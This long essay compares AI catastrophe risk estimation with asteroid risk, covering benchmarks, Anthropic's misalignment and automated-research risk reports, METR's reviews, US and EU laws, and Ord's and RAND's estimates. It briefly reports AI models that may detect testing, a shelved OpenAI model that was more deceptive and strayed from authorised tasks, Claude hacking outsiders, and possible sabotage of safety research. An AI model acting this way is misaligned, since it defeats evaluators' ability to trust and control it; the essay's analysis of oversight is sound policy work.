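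The participants also thought benchmarks were a weak basis for estimating risk. A benchmark can show that an AI has an ability, but not how often criminals will use it or how much harm they will do. Companies may train their AI models to do well on a popular test, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In the cyber risk models, the experts had to judge AI's skill at deceiving people partly from its scores on hacking puzzles, because the team had no suitable test of deception. If developers generally underestimate what their systems can do, every risk model that uses their test results will be wrong in the same direction. More realistic tests would help, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses.

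Validating the model may be the hardest problem. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to compare with. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims often keep attacks secret, and incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find for comparison.

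Researchers can still check parts of a model. For example, they could give novices the same task with and without AI and compare the difference in results with the experts' estimate for that stage. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies are run. One of their models already predicts that once AI can do every task in BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and attacks don't increase, the model is probably wrong.

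Participants expected several models to be more useful than one. If models with different assumptions rank three defences in the same order, a government can reasonably start with the top-ranked defence, even if the models disagree about the total loss. Participants also favoured updating a model when an important assumption changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI, instead of waiting for an annual review.

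They warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds because, like Carlsmith's six premises, the estimates leave out other routes to harm. A low total is therefore poor evidence that an AI system is safe. But the estimate for an individual scenario can easily be too high, so these figures are not always minimums.

### Events that nobody has listed

A scenario missing from the model can add more to the expected loss than all the others together, and better data on familiar attacks wouldn't reveal it. Suppose an attack that nobody has thought of has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. It would add $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, nearly 20 times the total in the invented example.

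Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. They defend this by arguing that new kinds of attack probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. They may well be right about ordinary losses, but the argument is weaker for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because the worst event may have no precedent.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a continuing effort to imagine more of the third kind. One team would write detailed stories of how a catastrophe could happen, including what might have prevented it. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for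 a living, would then estimate its probability and the losses. The two teams would work independently and repeat the exercise regularly, and decision-makers would combine the results.

Keeping the groups apart is sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a story may overestimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because an underwriter can give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability.

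They point to American terrorism insurance as a precedent. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and specified the location, the wind and the area affected. This is a good precedent for estimating damage, but the insurers did not have to say how likely the attack was. For AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the damage, and underwriters have no past claims from AI catastrophes to draw on. Their figures would still be subjective probabilities, much like those from the surveys of AI experts.

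Even after a hundred stories, no one can know how many possibilities remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this uncertainty. Their proposal is more convincing as a way to find gaps in protection than as a way to calculate the total risk. A company that reads about an attack it had never considered can check whether any of its safeguards would stop that attack. If none would, it can fix the gap before the underwriters agree on a probability.

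## Company risk reports and legal thresholds for AI

AI companies and governments have to decide what makes a model too dangerous to release, although people do not agree on the probability of a disaster. Most set a threshold in advance. Companies usually define theirs by what a model can do, while legislators define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The main rules in California, New York and the European Union do not specify how probable that catastrophe may be.

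### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a level of probability and harm above which someone must act or must refrain from acting. For example, astronomers issue a warning when an asteroid's chance of impact reaches 1%. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. For instance, a company might promise extra protection for any model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

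A hypothetical example shows how the risk from a model can change even when its ability doesn't. Suppose 20 people a year try to make such a weapon, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance of an attack in any year is then 1 in 50,000. A model that makes each person ten times as likely to succeed raises it to 1 in 5,000, which is too high if the government tolerates at most 1 in 10,000. If safeguards stop nine in ten of these people from getting the model's help, the chance falls to about 1 in 26,000, which is acceptable. But if 100 people try instead of 20, the chance is about 1 in 5,300 even with the safeguards, which is again above the limit.

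Companies prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test, at least roughly and on harmless substitutes for the real task, whether a model makes novices ten times more likely to succeed, but they cannot test how many people will try. They can also apply a capability threshold before anyone outside the company has used the model. A less creditable reason is that a capability threshold lets them avoid publishing a probability that others could hold them to.

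In 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks for managing severe risks. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea behind these frameworks partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some dangers as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. The comparison makes the frameworks look slightly better than they are, because a landmine either exists or doesn't, while an AI model's abilities come in degrees and the company that built the model usually measures them.

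The measurements are also becoming less useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that its most concrete tests of research ability no longer register improvements. Once a model passes every task in a test, the test cannot show whether the next model is better.

Anthropic had already changed its approach in February 2026, when it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous models. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's tests of one model, the new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, keeps a public plan for improving safety, and gives its leaders and board a veto over large advances in capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,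 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change any of it at any time.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

Misalignment means that an AI model has goals or habits its developer did not intend. Anthropic's staff use its models heavily to write code and generate data, so a misaligned model could plant flaws in software or distort the results of safety research. The company began rating this danger with a trial run, which *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described as practice for future obligations.

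| Date of report | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Low |

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is 186 pages long, covers the company's models as of July. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is probably the most important: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also considered the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It thought it very unlikely that a model had undiscovered, severe misalignment in all its behaviour. If hidden misalignment appeared only in particular situations, Anthropic expected little harm and thought safeguards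 would probably prevent a catastrophe. It considered safeguards only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model was misaligned throughout.

Anthropic offered four lines of evidence for "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it had trained these models, and tests of how they behaved. Each one alone supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case.

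The combined strength of the four pieces of evidence against misalignment depends on whether they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and each piece is three times as likely to turn up if the model is not. If the pieces are independent, the odds against misalignment go from 4 to 1 to 324 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same assumption, they count as a single piece and the chance is nearly 8%. One such assumption is that the models seldom recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic acknowledges, in the limitations of its assessment, that they may do so more often than it believes.

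The rating rose mainly because Anthropic had become less certain. In the system card it published with a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that "low rather than very low" reflects increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise an estimate. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%, for an average of about 0.11%. If an unexpected incident raises the chance of the worse case to 30%, the average nearly triples to 0.31%, even though nobody has measured any new danger.

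### METR's review

On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published a review of the misalignment argument in Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

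These judgements are consistent. METR accepted the conclusion but only the part of the argument that relied on the model's limited abilities, and that part gets weaker with every improvement in the models. A finding that a model has safe goals might carry over to a successor trained in a similar way, but a finding that it is too weak to do much damage doesn't carry over at all, so July's "low" rating is little evidence about models released since. Anthropic warns that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. It gave Fable 5.1 the same "low" rating on misalignment while describing its ability to carry out cyberattacks as among the strongest of any model it had released.

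A government could reasonably use METR's best guess for some decisions, such as which danger to study first. But if it wanted proof of safety before allowing a release, it would have to conclude that Anthropic had not provided it.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic also assesses the risk that AI will speed up research, especially AI research. A fast enough speedup could upset the balance of power between countries or produce dangerous systems before anyone knew how to control them. In February Anthropic rated this risk very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the evidence adequately supported that rating.

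METR returned to the question with far more access, and four of its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic's policy describes as "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's main study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from the study that the models had crossed the threshold.

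Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration.

Acting on expectation is sensible when precautions take a long time to prepare, as they do for asteroids. A company that waits for proof of rapid acceleration might have no time left to strengthen its safeguards. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, so nobody can say whether Anthropic should have made its announcement in August or could have waited until the spring. A threshold based on observed acceleration would not have settled the timing either. If the threshold were a doubling of the earlier pace,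 METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times that pace would include values both below and above it.

### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI has applied two different tests to its Astra models. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of the first Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. This test is a capability threshold that puts the burden of proof on the company, so a model can trigger it without anyone showing that it has the dangerous ability.

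Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

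Behaviour is a useful third thing to test, because two models with equal abilities can differ in how often they deceive people. The episode is decent evidence that internal standards can make a company give something up. It is weaker evidence about the level of risk, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what a failure meant.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's AI model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human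 oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers choose their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, but they must publish a framework that explains the thresholds and then follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

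New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended act adopts California's definition, which has a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and drops the prohibition. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

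The European Union asks for more analysis. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories model each systemic risk using scenarios of how it could cause harm (Measure 3.3) and estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). Their methods must be at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define this phrase. The estimate can be a number, as in the quantitative models of cyberattacks, or a word such as "moderate". Signatories then decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with tiers they define themselves, mainly in terms of capabilities.

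| | Who checks | Largest fine | Numerical limit on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act and code | EU's AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

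Omitting a numerical risk limit from the law is defensible while the methods for estimating risk are this immature, since companies could probably produce whatever figure the law demanded. But a developer that privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% can comply with SB 53 as easily as one that puts it at 0.01%, provided both publish their frameworks and follow them. The American state laws mainly require companies to explain how they manage risk, without specifying how much is too much.

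### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislators have proposed going further. As of 4 December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from unintended model behavior. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18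 months.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and it would have overridden some state rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company responded by saying the wording on state law was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

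Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than any threshold. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If models needed approval before release, the company would have to persuade the regulator that the estimate was wrong or the risk acceptable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent, which is very hard to do when the estimated chance is 2%.

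### The company's stake in the answer

Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from the models whose risks they assess. A rating of "high" could delay a product, help competitors and alarm investors. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also concluded that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test for society, partly because the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Most companies would reach a similar conclusion about themselves. The August report includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Claude, the AI being assessed.

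A company can describe the same danger quite differently when its incentives change. When it sells shares, it has good legal reasons to mention everything that might go wrong. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the October filing warned that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. This does not contradict a rating of "low" for July's models, but someone who read only the filing would probably be more worried.

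David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that changing particular rules or laws won't be enough unless the companies' culture changes too.

The policy campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objected that the company's new scaling policy abandons earlier promises to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later walked back the letter. In a long reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that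 the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei's broader reply is that Anthropic has repeatedly chosen safety even when this hurt its business. It supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Its filters against biological weapons also block some legitimate biology requests, and competitors sometimes advertise their looser limits. It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks a company can raise standards across the industry only if it is among the leaders.

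These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers seriously, but weak evidence that its estimates are correct. A careful company can still be wrong, and one that believes the world is safer if it leads AI development has a motive to conclude that its own models are safe enough to keep developing.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

An outside review helps only if the reviewers can see the evidence and publish what they find. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. METR changed only minor wording and details after the company commented. For the November review, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

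Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence for the conclusion about faster progress, so readers have to trust METR. One writer who doubts that AI progress is about to accelerate dramatically complained that the report left out too much. Cotra, who is far more alarmed, also wanted much more concrete evidence made public.

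KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration under way. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

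This is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence for a danger could make the danger worse. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. METR is a poor substitute for such a regulator. It takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and can examine a company only when invited. A bank cannot refuse to admit its examiners, but Anthropic, which has promised six METR staff access much like an employee's, could presumably withdraw that promise.

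### What "low" means

Anthropic has not published the probabilities that its risk ratings correspond to. In one version of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the risk from misalignment remains low, and in another version, with practically identical surrounding sentences, that it remains very low. Without probabilities, it is hard to know whether anything of substance changed.

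The meaning of "catastrophic" varies even more. Anthropic uses the word in its plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. Under SB 53, an incident that seriously injures 51 people can count as catastrophic. A model with a negligible chance of causing a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense might therefore still have a considerable chance of causing one as SB 53 defines it.

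Anthropic also distinguishes between marginal risk, which is the risk its own models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk, which is the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The distinction is useful because five companies could each truthfully report a low marginal risk if the other four already sold equally dangerous models. Even the figures that do appear can be hard to interpret. The February report prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, which could mean an increase from 2% to 3% or from 0.02% to 0.03%.

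Risk also accumulates from one report to the next. Suppose a company publishes a report every six months, and "low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe before the next one. After ten years of "low" ratings, the total chance is about 18%. If "low" means 0.1%, the total is about 2%. People who would accept a 2% chance might well refuse an 18% chance, but the published reports would look the same in both cases.

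Anthropic could partly fix this by publishing a probability range for each word, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. In the panel's reports, "very unlikely" means a chance of up to 10%. Anthropic's figures would be rough, and critics would quote them without the caveats. But Anthropic already distinguishes "low" from "very low" and moved from one to the other in August, so its assessors must have some idea of where the boundary is.

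## Two attempts to compare AI and asteroids

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put asteroids and AI in the same table in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's future. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with ours). In 2024 RAND assessed the same two dangers for the US government. It published the average time between asteroid impacts of different sizes, but declined to give a probability for AI.

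### How Ord reached his figures

Ord discussed the estimates below in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
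| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord based his asteroid estimate on astronomers' counts. Astronomers think there are four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and that they have found them all. The chance that an asteroid that large hits the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. None of the four is on course to hit in the next hundred years, so Ord puts the chance for this century at no more than a hundredth of that, or 1 in 150 million. Comets of that size are about as likely to hit as asteroids seemed before the surveys, and astronomers cannot rule them out in the same way.

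Ord then had to judge what an impact would do to humanity, which astronomy can't settle. Astronomers have found about 95% of the roughly 920 asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across. If asteroids of at least 1 kilometre hit every 650,000 years on average, as Nesvorný and colleagues calculated, there is about a 1 in 130,000 chance that one of the undiscovered 5% will hit this century. If these were the only danger, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 would imply that about one such impact in eight permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Whether that fraction is right is unknown, because nobody knows how large an asteroid has to be to cause even a global catastrophe.

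The AI estimate is the product of two numbers. Ord thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future. The first number matched surveys of both AI researchers and the public, but there is much less evidence for the second. Ord's main reason for it was that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Their views are some evidence, though they are a self-selected group.

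Like Carlsmith, Ord counts a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, so his 10% estimate is not comparable with forecasts of extinction alone.

### How wrong the figures could be

In the caption to the table, Ord says that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds this margin surprisingly narrow and suggests that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain. A commenter there proposes that the 3 may come from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which changes a number by at most a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. That would not show that Ord picked the right power of ten.

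In the interview, Ord said that 2% was not all that different from his 10%, because in such an uncertain area a little evidence can change someone's estimate by a factor of five. He also thought that people should do much the same things whether the risk was 2% or 10%.

The ranking of AI above asteroids is more certain than the figures behind it. Ord's estimate for AI is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets, so the order holds throughout his stated margin of error. AI would still rank higher if his AI estimate were 300 times too high and his asteroid estimate 300 times too low. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI is 3,800 times Ord's asteroid figure. But the ranking doesn't hold for every informed opinion. David Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's argument implied a chance of only about 1 in 5 million by 2070, which would put AI below asteroids.

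Some of Ord's other claims need more accurate figures. *Critical review of The Precipice* points out that the book's main thesis is that humanity is passing through a period of unusually high risk that cannot last long. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, but at 1 in 100 it would have a 90% chance, and the period could last much longer.

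It is also unclear what the AI estimate covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. If he left those out of the 1 in 10, his estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher.

### What Congress asked for and what RAND delivered

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risks. According to the text on GovInfo, the first report was due within a year of 23 December 2022, and another is due every ten years. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI.

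The Act requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, it requires such estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible" (GovInfo text). The department commissioned the RAND assessment to help meet these requirements. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* announced the assessment on 31 October 2024.

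The first three columns of this table give the assessment's figures for asteroids. The last two give the intervals as probabilities, calculated with the formula for return periods.

| Diameter | Area devastated | Average interval | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | City | 100 years | 26% | 63% |
| About 300 m | Country | 100,000 years | 0.03% | 0.1% |
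| About 3 km | Whole world | 10 million years | 0.0003% | 0.001% |

The interval for 30-metre asteroids is probably too short. Objects of about 10 metres hit every 10 to 30 years by most of the estimates above, and objects of about 60 metres hit every few thousand years, which suggests an interval of several hundred years for 30-metre objects.

RAND's interval implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of an impact by a 3-kilometre asteroid in a century. That is ten times Ord's figure, but the two do not conflict because they measure different things. RAND's interval is a long-run average that includes asteroids astronomers have already found and ruled out for this century. It also includes every impact by an asteroid of that size, whether or not humanity would recover.

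Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They quote surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave a 2% or 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they treat these figures as a record of opinion and a reason for more research.

### Why RAND avoided probabilities

Under the heading "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", Willis and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that there is little evidence to base probabilities on. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists understand extreme climate change poorly. Willis and colleagues considered asking experts for probabilities in a structured way, but expected to have little confidence in the answers because of these gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction from AI on similar grounds.

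Their second reason is that the six risks arise from very different processes and the evidence for each is of a different kind. Analysts usually rank risks by expected loss, but Willis and colleagues thought that a ranking by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

They also separate uncertainty that more evidence would reduce from irreducible uncertainty about things nobody can know in advance, such as whether there will be a nuclear war. Research can sometimes make irreducible uncertainty reducible. They think irreducible uncertainty prevents reliable estimates of every risk in the assessment except asteroids and supervolcanoes. This is probably too sweeping for AI, because researchers can test whether a training method still works on more capable systems, though they can't find out by experiment whether governments will act in time.

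RAND compares the risks by what could cause them, what harm they could do, how good the evidence is and what people could do about them, rather than by their probabilities. Harm includes deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities. Willis and colleagues describe how each disaster might unfold so that planners can see where to intervene. They sort possible measures into those that prevent the event, interrupt it, limit the damage or help with recovery. They leave the recovery entry for AI blank because a catastrophe could happen in too many unknown ways.

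A chart then compares the hazards by the quality of the evidence and how far the damage would spread. Small asteroids are well understood and their effects are regional, so agencies can start planning with the methods they already use for other disasters. AI is poorly understood and could affect the whole world, so the assessment recommends research, new institutions, and plans that would work in many different futures.

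This helps an official decide what kind of work each danger needs, but not how much to spend on each. It also still involves some judgements of likelihood. Willis and colleagues write that there is no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity in the next 30 years, and many readers will take this to mean that it's unlikely. Elsewhere they warn against that inference, because low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability. Even a range as wide as 0.01% to 20% would have shown which of the two they meant.

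### Evidence that overrides a starting opinion

Ord and RAND's researchers could give similar answers on asteroids because observations of an orbit soon outweigh an astronomer's initial belief. Suppose one astronomer thinks a new asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and another thinks the chance is one in a million. They then make ten independent observations, and each result is ten times as likely if the asteroid will miss as if it will hit. Together these multiply the odds against an impact by 10 billion. The first astronomer now puts the chance at 1 in 10 billion and the second at 1 in 10 million billion, but this remaining disagreement doesn't affect any decision.

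Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will end in disaster, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. Safety tests go well, and both agree that such results are three times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. The first person's estimate falls to 25% and the second's to about 1 in 30,000. Both have applied the same rule to the same evidence, but the first would still want drastic precautions and the second might want none.

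Ord says he uses ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and he accepts that people will reach different figures because there is so little evidence about AI. He argues that a person deciding what to do should start with a realistic estimate, rather than give a radical claim a tiny probability until someone proves it, though he says that rule may help science filter out false discoveries. He thinks a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of losing control to a more intelligent system could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

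This is a good argument against starting near zero, but it does not show that 20% is the right starting point. Starting at 1%, because companies have strong reasons to keep their products under control, is not obviously less realistic. Ord acknowledges that large estimates of uncertain risks could change the most when new evidence arrives. His estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is therefore much more likely to look wrong in ten years than his 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids, even if both were sensible when he made them.

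### The missing baseline

Astronomers have a natural baseline because asteroids would hit the Earth at roughly the same rate if there were no people on it. The length of human history also provides a rough check on natural risks as a whole. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each of them, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 500 million, so the true risk is probably much lower. Ord puts the limit below 1 in 2,000 per century. The same reasoning is nearly useless for dangers from modern technology, because industrial civilisation has lasted only a couple of centuries, which gives a limit of about 50% per century, and AI more capable than humans has no record.

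There is also no baseline in which people do nothing about AI, because people have to build it. In estimating the total risk at 1 in 6, Ord already assumes that the world will respond to the dangers as they become more obvious. If people kept mostly ignoring them, he would say 1 in 3, though he admits that "business as usual" is hard to define. He therefore expects the response to halve the total risk. A reader who learns that a new law would halve the risk from AI has to ask whether Ord had already assumed such a law.

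An estimate of AI risk can also affect the risk itself, whereas an asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on what people believe about it. In the interview, the philosopher Arden Koehler suggested that the clearer the danger becomes, the less likely anyone is to finish building the system. Ord was not reassured, because governments built nuclear weapons partly because they were so destructive, and the people who go ahead with a dangerous project tend to be those who think it is safe. Suppose five companies could each build a risky system, and they put the chance of disaster at 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. If each would accept a risk of up to 5%, the first company builds it, even though the average estimate is about 22%.

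Unlike asteroids, AI also brings benefits. Willis and colleagues use the term "net risk" for the risk that remains after accounting for the benefits of its source and the effect of any precautions. Suppose a pause in AI development would remove a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI, but would also delay medicines that could cut the risk of a catastrophic pandemic from 3% to 1%. The combined risk would be about 3% with the pause and 2% without it. With other figures, the pause would lower the combined risk, so a high estimate of the risk from AI is not enough to decide what to do. Reducing the risk from asteroids has few such drawbacks besides the expense, at least until someone launches a deflection mission.

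### When the argument itself is wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

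P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of X given A. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so looking for flaws in the argument could change the answer far more than refining the original calculation would.

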